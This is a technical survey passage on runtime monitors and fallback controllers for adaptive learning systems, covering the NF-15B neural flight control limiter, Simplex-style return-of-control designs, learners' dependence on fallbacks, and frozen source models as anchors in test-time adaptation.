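The test pilot would accept only a mild jolt when the networks disengaged. Normal acceleration, which presses the pilot into the seat and is 1 g in level flight, could change by no more than 2 g from trimmed flight, and lateral acceleration by no more than 0.5 g. The engineers also wanted structural loads to stay below 80% of the design limit load, the largest load expected in service.

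The first monitor compared sixteen measurements with fixed limits. It required, for example, an altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and an angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees. If any measurement left its range, the aircraft reverted to the conventional control laws. The pilot could choose between a narrow and a wide set of limits.

Larson and colleagues report that when the engineers inserted a nose-up hardover in simulation, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. When they inserted a hardover in roll, the lateral acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not trip, although they judged the response unacceptable.

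The pitch test repeats the problem of the car close to a wall. By the time the aircraft reached the 6 g limit, it had already left the recoverable set. Lowering the normal-acceleration limit enough to stop a hardover in time was not practical, because the flight tests included turns at 3 g and 4 g. In the roll test, the limit was too loose. The wide set allowed 1 g of lateral acceleration, so a response could violate the pilot's 0.5 g requirement without tripping the monitor.

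### The floating limiter

The replacement came from work with West Virginia University. In *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) first designed a monitor that followed many signals, including tracking errors, the networks' outputs and the sums of their weights. They examined 36 signals and found none redundant, because a fault could appear first in any of them, but they cut the list to six because a simpler monitor was easier to validate. The limiter that Larson and colleagues describe acts on the three networks' commands.

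Each command was a demand for angular acceleration. The floating limiter handled it as follows:

1. It placed a window around the command. In pitch, the window extended 52 degrees per second squared to either side.
2. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the actuators could move.
3. The window moved to re-centre itself on the command, but no faster than a set drift rate.
4. If the command reached the edge of the window, the limiter passed on only the value at the edge. It also sent the network a signal to stop learning and started a persistence counter.
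5. If the command moved back inside in time, the counter returned to zero.
6. If the command stayed at the edge for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the aircraft reverted to the conventional laws.

A separate range limit, 300 degrees per second squared in pitch, caused a reversion whenever the command exceeded it.

The stop-learning signal prevents a runaway feedback loop. While the limiter is clipping a command, the tracking error may persist because the full correction never reaches the control surfaces. Without the signal, the learning rule would respond to this error by increasing the weights further, making the network's commands even larger.

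Engineers can use these settings to calculate how much a faulty network could do. Suppose that no failure has occurred, the pitch command is zero and the window drifts at 1 degree per second cubed. If the command suddenly jumps to 200 degrees per second squared, the limiter passes on 52, and the window's edge moves only to 52.1 by the time the counter runs out 0.10 seconds later. The network has then commanded a change in pitch rate of about 5 degrees per second, whatever its weights. Without the limiter, it would have commanded a change of 20 degrees per second in the same time, and nothing would yet have stopped it.

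The window could miss a fault that grew slowly enough. After a simulated failure, the limiter let the pitch window drift at up to 90 degrees per second cubed in some cases. A false command that grew slightly more slowly than this would never touch the window's edge, and would take a little over three seconds to reach the range limit. The fixed limits on the aircraft's motion might trip before then, so the earlier monitor was still useful.

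### Testing the limiter with simulated faults

The floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g in the simulation where the fixed limits had allowed 10.5 g. The engineers then tested it during full rolls, tightening turns at 4 g and rolling reversals at 3 g. They repeated each manoeuvre, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. A loads model calculated the forces on the airframe.

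Larson and colleagues give detailed results for a hardover from level flight after two kinds of simulated damage. In one, the engineers altered the response of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, to make the aircraft less stable. In the other, they locked the left stabilator.

| | Altered canards, with limiter | Altered canards, without | Locked stabilator, with limiter | Locked stabilator, without |
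|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak normal acceleration | about 2.5 g | 11 g | about 2.5 g | 8.5 g |
| Peak lateral acceleration | under 0.25 g | 2.5 g | under 0.25 g | 1.75 g |
| Peak load on forward fuselage, as share of design limit | well below 80% | over 200% | well below 80% | over 150% |

A peak of 2.5 g is 1.5 g above level flight, so it meets the pilot's requirement. A hardover between two of the chosen moments could in principle do more harm. The team did not fly a condition if a simulated fault in it produced more than 80% of the design limit load. The exception was when further analysis attributed part of the load to the pre-programmed stick movements and new runs with recorded pilot inputs stayed within the limit.

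The simulator also had errors. Bomben and colleagues found that the altered canards degraded the real aircraft less than the simulator predicted. That error was on the safe side, but other errors might not be.

### When the limiter tripped too soon

In a few simulated cases, the floating limiter reverted to the conventional laws within a few time steps of engagement or partway through a manoeuvre. Larson and colleagues report that this usually involved the pitch limit and occurred with the largest stabilator and canard failures. Adaptation can help most in these cases, and the network legitimately needs to make large, fast corrections. The engineers worked around the problem by replacing the simulator's pre-programmed stick movements with recorded inputs from human pilots, who compensated better for the damage.

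In flight, the limiter caused no nuisance trips during normal piloting, but Bomben and colleagues report a few disengagements during aggressive flying. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* attributes the only safety disengagements to very aggressive pilot inputs. Unlike a test pilot, a pilot whose aircraft has just lost part of its tail may be unable to avoid such inputs.

The limiter's settings also depended on the time of the failure, which would not be available on an aircraft in service. The engineers wanted a tight limiter before the failure because a healthy aircraft needs little correction. After the failure, the network needed freedom to respond, and later it needed enough range to hold the aircraft in its new balance. The engineers therefore gave the window one drift rate before the failure, another for the three seconds after it and a third from then on. In pitch, with the stabilator locked at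 its trimmed position, the rates were 1, 50 and 90 degrees per second cubed.

The flight computers could change these settings on time because they were simulating the failure. The engineers chose separate drift rates according to the type and size of the failure, so they tuned the monitor using information that the networks did not have when they adapted. To handle an unexpected failure, a designer would have to add a reliable failure detector or choose one compromise setting for every case.

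### Did adaptation help?

With the locked stabilator, the answer from the 2006 flights was mixed. Two pilots held formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. These are their ratings for precise tracking:

| Stabilator position | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
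| Trim | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in both |

Pilot A's two ratings for the same failure suggest that practice mattered as much as the network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes observed that the pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll.

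The networks improved the pitch response, and in one case they also cut the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands by about 30%. But pilot B's ratings of 7 reflect pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and sustain each other. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to one weight in the pitch network that fed roll motion into the pitch command. A larger weight in the roll network could have offset the effect, but the roll errors lay within the dead zone, which restrains learning, so that weight barely changed.

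Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a deeper fault in the choice of inputs. One input was the feedback controller's output, which the system computed from the same tracking error as the learning signal. The input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so their product, eB, kept pushing the weight in one direction. Signals between the research computer and the flight control computers also arrived four to five time steps late (roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds), which made the problem worse by causing errors that no choice of weights could remove. The weights grew in response until the aircraft oscillated.

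The team removed that input, simplified the dead zones and slowed the learning. In later flights with surface failures, the revised network performed significantly better than both the first network and the research control laws without adaptation.

Adaptation helped more clearly when the engineers made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports measured stability margins, which are how much the control loop could change before the aircraft became unstable. At the most severe setting flown with adaptation, the loop could lose about 18% of its gain (the strength of its response to an error) without adaptation and about 44% with it. The phase margin, the extra lag the loop can tolerate, rose from 17 to 46 degrees.

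These figures describe the network after one series of manoeuvres. When the pilot repeated the last one, a stick movement of steadily increasing frequency, the network's weights kept changing and the loop gain kept rising. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but its stability margin at high frequencies shrank. Bosworth warns that if the gain kept growing, it could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule had no measurement of stability margin, so it could respond only once the aircraft had begun to oscillate.

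### Limits on state, command and rate

Limits on state apply to the quantities engineers ultimately care about, such as acceleration, and they work whatever the cause of the problem. However, they act late, because the aircraft has to move before they trip. The NF-15B team would have preferred to limit structural load directly and tried to install the loads model on the aircraft, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model was not accurate enough anyway, because they had to keep adjusting its limits after flights.

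A limit on the command acts before the aircraft moves. However, an aircraft with a jammed tail surface may need a large, steady correction just to fly level, and a fixed limit that permits this correction also permits a hardover of the same size.

Limiting the rate of change resolves much of this conflict, because useful corrections of that size can build up gradually, while a hardover is sudden. The window also allows small, fast corrections. The rate limit does not stop a harmful command that builds up gradually, so the NF-15B also kept its range and state limits.

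Engineers can test the worst command the limiter will pass, so it gives an assurance case the kind of independent bound that the takeover distance in the braking example required. But it does not ensure good handling. Pilot B's roll oscillation happened with the limiter working and the network engaged, and the stability margin shrank slowly, without any sudden command for the limiter to catch.

The flights also left the fallback partly untested. In the simulator used by Napolitano and colleagues, returning to the conventional laws removed the simulated failure. Bomben and colleagues similarly describe a reversion in flight as a transition to the "baseline aircraft", and they ruled out larger stabilator failures because the jolt of that transition would have been excessive. After a reversion, the conventional laws were thus controlling a healthy aircraft, whereas after real damage they would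 have to control one with a jammed tail.

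## Giving control back to a component that is still learning

In the original Simplex architecture, as Phan and colleagues describe, the fallback took over after a dangerous command, and the complex controller usually stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. This suited software upgrades, because a takeover probably meant that the new version had a bug, which engineers would want to find before trying again. A self-adapting component may have no engineer watching it, and the cause of the takeover may soon pass. If the fallback stays in control permanently, the system loses the performance that justified adaptation.

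Staying on the fallback can also be unsafe. Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas delivers insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes, and its fallback turns the pump off. That is the right response to an overdose, but a patient cannot go without insulin indefinitely.

### Why return needs a stricter condition than takeover

The simplest rule is to return control as soon as the takeover condition stops holding, but this can make control switch repeatedly between the adaptive component and the fallback. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier braking example reaches the takeover distance of 49.8 metres at 20 metres per second, and the adaptive component holds that speed during the 0.3-second delay. The vehicle then has 43.8 metres left and needs 40 to stop. As the fallback brakes, the takeover distance shrinks faster than the distance to the obstacle. At 7.5 metres per second, the takeover condition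 stops holding and the adaptive component regains control 9.4 metres from the obstacle. Unless it brakes immediately, the fallback has to take over again, and the cycle repeats as the vehicle approaches the obstacle.

Rapid switching does not by itself break the safety guarantee. Phan and colleagues point out that the return rule cannot affect safety as long as it never allows a return while the takeover condition holds, because the monitor keeps checking every command. But switching can cause other problems. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, cite a pacemaker whose two controllers set different heart rates, so that switching between 65 and 120 beats per minute could make the patient dizzy. They blend the two controllers' outputs instead. On a small car, this cut departures from the track by 60%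 compared with the learned controller alone. However, they recommend blending only where the system can tolerate some violations, because the learned controller still has partial control near the safety limit.

A wide margin between the takeover and return thresholds also reduces switching. Phan and colleagues' simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and needs 0.2 metres to stop from that speed. It must stay at least 0.2 metres from obstacles, plus 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between its sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs five control steps to travel the extra 0.4 metres, so no new takeover can occur for at least four steps.

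For other plants, Phan and colleagues have the monitor simulate the plant under the learned controller for a fixed number of steps and return control only if no takeover would occur in that time. An earlier rule that they cite requires the plant to be safe for two steps whatever the controller does. The simulation can allow an earlier return because it uses the learned controller's actual behaviour. But its prediction applies only to the parameters used in the simulation, so it no longer applies if the component resumes learning after regaining control.

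A dwell time limits switching directly by keeping the fallback in control for a minimum period. A dwell time of one second allows at most one takeover per second. The period must also be long enough for the fallback to move the plant well inside the safety envelope. Otherwise the adaptive component starts again near the boundary and soon triggers another takeover.

### What to do with the learned parameters

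The designer also has to decide what happens to the component's parameters at takeover:

- **Keep learning as before.** The component's commands no longer reach the plant, so it may learn the wrong lesson. A rule like the F-15's, which responds to tracking error, would keep adjusting the weights for errors that they could not influence. The next return might then begin with a large, unsuitable command.
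- **Freeze the parameters.** This prevents such drift, and the F-15's limiter did something similar by telling the network to stop learning. But the component returns with the same parameters that led to the takeover. If the plant gets back into the same situation, the component will fail in the same way. A dwell time slows this cycle without ending it.
- **Restore an earlier version.** This undoes a bad update but, as with reverting to a source model, does not bring back the conditions of the original tests. It also discards what the component has learned about new conditions, and similar data may lead it to make the same bad update again.
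- **Correct the component by retraining.** The failure becomes training data, which can end the cycle. However, the component that returns is a new one that nobody has tested.

In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu et al. (2025) use violations caught by a monitor to retrain both a neural controller and the certificate that serves as evidence of its safety. The retraining raised the safety rate on two control tasks.

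### Neural Simplex: learning only while the fallback is in charge

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the learned controller and automatically returns control to it. The retraining uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and adjusts its parameters to increase a numerical reward. An action that would trigger a takeover receives a large penalty, and any other action receives a reward for performance.

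During a takeover, the learned controller runs in "shadow mode". At each step it proposes a command, and a simulator calculates what that command would have done to the plant over one step. The algorithm adds the result to a pool of training samples and updates the controller. The plant follows only the fallback, so the controller can learn from dangerous commands without executing them.

The learned controller's parameters do not change while it is in charge, so a return prediction based on simulation remains valid for it throughout that time. The prediction still depends on the plant model.

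Phan and colleagues tested the rover among twelve fixed obstacles. They first trained its controller for 5 million steps, with a penalty of 20,000 for an unrecoverable action and a reward of 10,000 for reaching the target. They then ran the complete system from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 runs and was in charge for 70,974 steps, or about 16 seconds of driving per affected run. Each of those steps produced one update. To measure the effect, they tested successive versions of the controller without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points:

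| Updates during takeovers | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| About 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| About 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| About 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Retraining was far more efficient than continuing the original training, where 3 million more samples helped less than these 71,000 updates. The takeovers had concentrated learning on situations that the controller handled badly. But after 20,000 updates, the controller took fewer unrecoverable actions while timing out more often and earning a lower average reward than at the start. Returning control at that point would have put a safer but somewhat worse-performing controller in charge.

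The artificial pancreas had to keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. Phan and colleagues undertrained its controller to represent one whose training did not match the patient. The controller regained control only if a simulation ran for ten time steps without a takeover. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting points, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. The average reward rose from 824 to 2,402 after retraining.

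These runs used one simplified linear model of the patient for both retraining and testing. The safety guarantee covered only low glucose. Turning off the pump cannot lower high glucose, so the upper limit affected the controller's reward but not the takeover condition.

### The Safe Continual Learning Machine: learning all the time

Cao and colleagues' Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine lets the component keep learning while it controls the plant. The component's command adds a learned correction to a fixed linear feedback term. The monitor uses an ellipsoidal envelope, sᵀPs ≤ 1, and triggers a takeover when sᵀPs reaches a threshold ε below 1. On a real four-legged robot, ε was 0.65 and the dwell time was ten steps.

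When the fallback takes over in state s, it sets a target state χs, where χ is a fraction chosen to place the target part of the way back to the centre of the envelope. It then calculates a linear feedback law that steers towards this target, using a plant model evaluated at the current state. The fallback is therefore only partly frozen, since its method is fixed but its feedback gains are new at each takeover. The calculation took between 0.01 and 0.04 seconds and ran continuously in parallel, so that a recent result was always ready. Cao and colleagues noticed that the solver they used for real-time tests found solutions less consistently than a slower alternative, and without a solution there is no verified fallback.

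The dwell time comes from the speed at which the fallback approaches its target. Suppose that a score for the distance to the target starts at E and shrinks by at least a factor β at every step. To bring it down to δ, the fallback needs

τ ≥ (ln δ − ln E) / ln β

steps, rounded up. If each step removes at least 20% of the score (β = 0.8), reducing it to a tenth takes 11 steps. Return then happens when the time is up. If the state's score is still above ε, the takeover condition holds and the fallback starts again.

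The takeover also changes what the component learns from. Reinforcement learning algorithms of this kind store experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly train on samples from it. During the dwell time, the system replaces the component's learned correction in the buffer with the correction that would have produced the fallback's command. The component therefore learns from the fallback's safe actions, whereas in Neural Simplex it learns from its own penalised unsafe actions.

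The safety theorem rests on three conditions:

- The error in the plant model cannot change faster than a known multiple of the change in the state.
- The solver finds a feedback law that shrinks the distance score by the factor β at each step, despite that error. The ellipsoid used for this score must also match the original envelope to within a factor η, slightly above 1.
- The settings satisfy (1 − χ)²ηε + χ²ε ≤ 0.5.

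The last condition keeps the plant inside the original envelope on its way to the target. Any state along the way is the target plus a deviation. On the original scale, the deviation's score is at most (1 − χ)²ηε and the target's score is χ²ε. The score of a sum is never more than twice the sum of the two scores, so if these two values add up to at most 0.5, the state's score is at most 1. With ε at 0.65, χ must lie between about 0.13 and 0.87 even if η is barely above 1.

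The theorem applies only after takeover, so engineers also need a limit on how far the component can move the plant in one control period. The design sets a fixed maximum size for the learned correction, which is a starting point for finding that limit.

Cao and colleagues tested the design on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained the controller under randomly varied friction, then ran it with friction outside that range. The cart had to stay within 0.9 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians of upright. From three starting conditions, they compared the complete design with the pre-trained controller and with a controller that kept learning without a fallback. They did this after two, three, four and five episodes of learning, when the component was still likely to make mistakes. The complete design stayed within the limits throughout, and the other two controllers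 did not.

The controller was trained in a simulator to walk at 0.6 metres per second, then commanded to walk at 0.35 on the real robot. The pre-trained controller broke the safety limits, and continued learning without a fallback did not reliably keep the robot safe. The complete design stayed within the limits from its first 15-second episode. These tests support the theorem, but the results are plotted paths from a small number of runs, so they cannot show how often a rare failure would occur.

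### Successors from the same group

The group published several extensions in 2025. *Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested a version on a cart-pole and two four-legged robots. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) focused on ground that changes under the robot. The paper objects that the fallback in Neural Simplex and similar designs uses a fixed plant model, which can fail on ice or uneven terrain. Its own fallback updates the model from the latest sensor data at each takeover.

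They also specify where the robot must be when the learning component gets control back. The component may learn freely inside an inner region, whose limits were 70% of the safety limits in their test. When the robot leaves this region, the fallback takes over and must bring it back inside by the end of the dwell time. A formula gives the minimum dwell time that guarantees this. With their settings, the minimum is three steps, and they used ten.

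If the guarantee fails, the takeover rule may not trigger again when it is needed. As printed, it triggers when the robot was inside the inner region at the last step and is outside it now. If the plant model is wrong and the robot is still outside when the dwell time ends, the component regains control, and no new crossing triggers another takeover. A monitor that checks whether the robot is outside, instead of whether it has just crossed the boundary, would avoid this.

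In a simulated landscape with obstacles, the system completed the course after 4,500 episodes in 45.4 seconds using 22,278 joules, compared with 59.3 seconds and 29,271 joules for the fallback alone. After 1,500 episodes, however, the system had collided with an obstacle. This does not contradict the theorem, because the safety set limited only errors in the robot's forward speed and body height, which protects against falls but not collisions.

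*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) changed how the component learns from takeovers. It stores the fallback's experience and the component's own in separate buffers, and draws a larger share of training samples from the fallback's buffer as the safety score rises, with higher scores meaning more danger. At a score of 0.5, three of every five samples come from the fallback, and at 1, all five do. This prevents thousands of ordinary samples from crowding out rare experience near the safety limits.

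Mao and colleagues tested their system on a course with uneven ground and unexpected ice. It finished in 45.3 seconds, compared with 55.5 for the fallback alone. A Neural Simplex controller collided and another runtime assurance design fell, both after two of the four waypoints. These results fit the group's objection to fixed plant models, but they report only one outcome per design and built the competing versions themselves.

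On a real robot, the system also withstood kicks, sideways pushes and a weight of about 4 pounds dropped on its back. The proof still requires the model's error to stay within a limit. Because the error might exceed that limit in extreme conditions, Mao and colleagues added a mechanism that estimates the error during operation and compensates for it. Safety in those conditions then depends on the estimator, as it did for the braking vehicle that estimated its own grip.

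### Planning the return

A monitor may have only milliseconds to decide whether the fallback should take over, but it has much longer to decide whether to return control, because the fallback keeps the system safe in the meantime. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference in a simulated self-driving car. The learned controller steers from camera images, and the fallback is the simulator's autopilot.

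To decide on a takeover, the monitor uses a neural network that quickly estimates each controller's speed and risk of collision, then picks the controller with the better combined score. To decide on a return, a planner simulates many possible futures with changes in weather, traffic and camera faults, and penalizes switching more heavily as the number of past switches grows. With 500 simulations per decision, planning took 0.94 seconds on average. Fixed rules also forbid a return at intersections, during lane changes and on roundabouts.

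Luo and colleagues drove each of four tracks 30 times. They compared a design with planned returns to the learned controller with a one-way design, in which the fallback kept control after a takeover. On three tracks, the median travel time was shorter with planned returns, at 152 seconds instead of 251, 362 instead of 565, and 106 instead of 146. On the fourth, the design with planned returns finished all 30 runs, while the autopilot and the one-way design finished none. The fallback was unverified and worse than the learned controller on that track, so staying with it was more dangerous than returning control.

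Planning helped most when a camera was permanently blocked. A two-way design that considered only the next step failed to finish 33 of 120 runs, because it sometimes gave control back to a controller that could not see properly. The version with planning failed to finish 6.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not verifiable. The method also relies on the learned controller's record from 111,800 simulated drives, and the controller did not change during the tests. If a component rewrites its own parameters, its record describes earlier versions, so the planner may return control to it based on skills it no longer has.

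### Does the learner come to rely on the fallback?

A component that learns behind a fallback may never encounter the consequences of its mistakes. It might learn to drive fast towards every obstacle because the fallback always brakes in time. The system would remain safe as long as the fallback worked, but any gap in the fallback's coverage would become much more dangerous.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested whether controllers become dependent on runtime assurance during training. The study trained 880 controllers in 88 combinations of task, algorithm and safety method, with ten random seeds for each, then ran every controller with and without runtime assurance. If performance dropped sharply without it, the controller had become dependent.

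The learned controllers sometimes depended on the fallback. They did not in the main tests of a simple pendulum. In a harder task, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two dimensions, slowing down as it got closer. With one kind of monitor, which predicted the path under the fallback, controllers docked in 92% of runs with the fallback and 34% without it. Results varied widely between random seeds, so two components with the same design could differ in how much they relied on the fallback.

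A different monitor used a safe set calculated in advance. With PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its current controller's experience, the docking results were:

| Training method | Docked, with fallback | Docked, without fallback | Average run without fallback | Steps that broke a limit without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 261 steps | 132 |
| No fallback, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 759 steps | 1.1 |
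| Fallback, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 230 steps | 155 |
| Fallback, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 703 steps | 1.2 |
| Fallback, its actions stored as the learner's own | 0% | 0% | 18 steps | 18 |

The controller trained with an unpenalised fallback could reach its destination without the fallback, but it broke a speed limit in about two-thirds of its steps. Its success rate alone would not reveal that it relied on the fallback for safety. The controller trained with neither a fallback nor a penalty behaved similarly, so the fallback had not caused the speeding. The fallback had kept the spacecraft safe, but without a penalty the controller had not learned to obey the speed limits itself.

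Storing the fallback's actions as if the learner had chosen them worked worst. Phan and colleagues had found the same with an inverted pendulum. They trained controllers for a million steps with two algorithms and tested each from 1,000 starting points. Controllers trained on the fallback's replacement actions produced an unrecoverable action in every test, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained on their own unsafe actions, with a penalty, never did, probably because a learner needs examples of bad actions to discover that they are bad.

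This is awkward for the Safe Continual Learning Machine, which also replaces unsafe actions in the replay buffer. Cao and colleagues nevertheless report that after 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking, their robot stayed safe when they turned the fallback off. Mao and colleagues found that their fallback was rarely active on a cart-pole after episode 50. The two teams may have succeeded because their components start with a fixed feedback law or learn from a reward for moving towards safety, and because Cao and colleagues' controller had already trained in a simulator. The algorithm also matters. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, replacing actions did no harm with SAC, which reuses older experience. With PPO, the pendulum fell after an average of 65 of 200 steps without the fallback. Still, turning off the fallback for single episodes provides much weaker evidence than a test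 over many seeds and starting points.

Some designs intentionally let the controller rely on the fallback. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller chooses both its command and how long to wait before the next one, since longer waits reduce communication. Removing the safety override and its penalty from training cut the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart-pole. The paper attributes this partly to the override providing a safety floor that the controller can exploit. That may be a reasonable trade-off, but an assurance case for such a system cannot treat the fallback as an independent second layer of protection, because the controller relies on it in ordinary operation.

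### Penalising and recording interventions

The most direct remedy is to penalise the learner when the fallback takes over. In the docking task, the penalty was only 0.001 for each step under the fallback, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. When the controller ran without the fallback, this penalty reduced violations from 155 steps per run to about one. However, the penalised controller took three times as long per run.

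A penalty does not always prevent dependence on the fallback. With the path-predicting monitor, penalised controllers in the two-dimensional task succeeded 73% of the time with the fallback and 46% without it. In the three-dimensional version, they succeeded about 90% of the time with or without it. Hamilton and colleagues did not test how the size of the penalty affects dependence. They found that the most reliable training method used no fallback and penalised actual violations, but a component learning on a real aircraft or robot cannot safely commit those violations.

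Penalties also depend on the monitor being right. A component that loses reward at each takeover learns to avoid whatever triggers the monitor. If the monitor does not detect a danger, such as the obstacles missing from Cai and colleagues' safety set, the penalty does not teach the component to avoid it.

Operators should therefore also record each intervention, including the state at takeover, the command that caused it, the component's parameters and how long the fallback kept control. A rising takeover rate could show that the component is getting worse or relying more on the fallback. A falling rate is harder to interpret, partly because [monitors can become less effective as the component improves](#). To distinguish improvement from hidden dependence on the fallback, engineers can copy the current parameters into a simulator and run them without the fallback, as Phan and colleagues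 did with successive versions of their rover's controller. They can then use the result to decide whether to return control, provided the component does not change again before then.

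## A frozen source model as the fallback

A rover can brake without recognising what is in front of it, but a pedestrian detector has no such simple substitute. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that in uncontrolled surroundings only neural networks can find pedestrians in ordinary camera images. A fallback controller that must avoid pedestrians would therefore often need the same kind of learned model it is meant to replace. Developers can instead keep the unadapted source model as the fallback.

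### How systems use the source copy

The most direct design runs the source model alongside the adapted model and uses the source model's answer after a takeover. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on networks that outline organs in medical scans. For each heart scan, the system adapts the source model for one step and measures the share of the image where the outlines before and after that step differ. If the share is high, the system returns the source model's outline. Otherwise it adapts a little further and returns the new outline.

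The heart scans came from an unfamiliar make of scanner. Adapting to every scan barely changed the average accuracy but made 58.7% of the 230 outlines worse. With the disagreement rule, the system returned the source model's outline for 130 scans, which reduced the share that got worse to 20.0% but also reduced the share that improved from 41.3% to 23.5%. Wang and colleagues had seen these scans while designing the rule, and they expect smaller benefits elsewhere. On a prostate benchmark not used in the design, the rule still reduced harmful changes, but returning the source model's outline for the same number of randomly chosen scans worked about as well.

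On another prostate benchmark, the source model's overlap with the expert outline (1 is perfect) averaged only 0.578 on the scans that the fallback rule sent back to it, compared with 0.869 on the rest. High disagreement was a sign that a scan was difficult rather than that adaptation had damaged the result. Average overlap across all scans was 0.739 with the fallback rule and 0.752 when every scan received one step of adaptation.

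The source model can also serve purely as a reference. Disagreement between models is a common monitoring tool, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes, and simple arithmetic shows what it can reveal. Adaptation adds an error only where the source model was right and the adapted model is wrong, and on such an input the two must disagree. If they disagree on a fraction d of inputs, then

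|adapted error − source error| ≤ d.

If the adapted model disagrees with the source model on 2% of inputs, adaptation cannot have raised the error rate by more than two percentage points. But an adapted model that has cut the error rate by 15 points must disagree on at least 15% of inputs, so an alarm set at 10% disagreement would stop a successful adaptation.

The factory inspection system in *Source-Free Test-Time Adaptation For Online Surface-Defect Detection* (2024) skips the update for an image if the prediction from a frozen copy of the model is not reliable enough.

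A third use of the source model is to restrain adaptation as it happens. An anchor adds a penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training objective, where ‖θ − θ₀‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the current and source parameters. The pull back towards the source is proportional to the distance the model has moved.

Alternatively, a "teacher" model can supply training targets for the adapting "student". Usually the teacher slowly follows the student, keeping 99.9% of its own parameter values at each update and taking 0.1% from the student. The original parameters then make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) froze the teacher instead. They repeated a sequence of corrupted photographs twenty times, using one simple training objective. The source model got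 18.0% right, while the student got 7.9% right with a moving teacher and 31.3% with a frozen one. However, freezing the teacher in CoTTA, a more elaborate method, reduced accuracy on the same photographs from 52.8% to 35.4%.

Keeping a copy of the source model need not double the memory for parameters. Tent, for example, changes so few parameters that a system can store their original values and share the rest. Running the copy adds more overhead than storing it. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) counts an ordinary adaptation step as about three forward passes, each equivalent to computing one prediction from an image. Running the source model adds a fourth. The paper's own method also processes a mirror image of each input, which brings the total to five passes, or 1.67 times the original computation. The extra working memory is negligible.

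### Blind anchoring

The source model's tests seldom cover the shifted data that made adaptation attractive, and the model's accuracy on that data can be very poor. The 2026 paper on source anchoring gives an extreme example with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76% of clean photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On CCC, a benchmark that applies continuously changing corruptions to such photographs, its accuracy is 37% at the easy level, 26% at the medium level and 1.3% at the hardest.

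Existing methods nevertheless keep pulling the adapted model towards this source at full strength, a failure that the paper calls blind anchoring. The pull grows with distance from the source, so it is strongest on a model that has had to change a lot to cope with the new conditions.

### The entropy gate

The paper's remedy, a method named RMemSafe, weakens the pull when the source model becomes undecided. It calculates the entropy of the source model's predictions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and subtracts it from 1:

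H = −(1 / log C) Σ p log p

R = max(0, 1 − H)

Here C is the number of classes and p is the probability that the source model gives to each. If the model puts all its probability on one class, R is 1. If it spreads its probability evenly over 10 of 1,000 classes, H is one third and R is 0.67. R then multiplies the anchor:

λR(1 + αH′ + βD)‖θ − θ₀‖².

H′ is the adapted model's scaled entropy, and D measures how far the two models' predictions diverge. The settings are λ = 2, α = 2 and β = 1. R also controls the strength of a filter that gives an image less weight in training when the two models disagree. If the filter's weight is w, the gated weight is Rw + (1 − R), so the filter has less effect as R falls.

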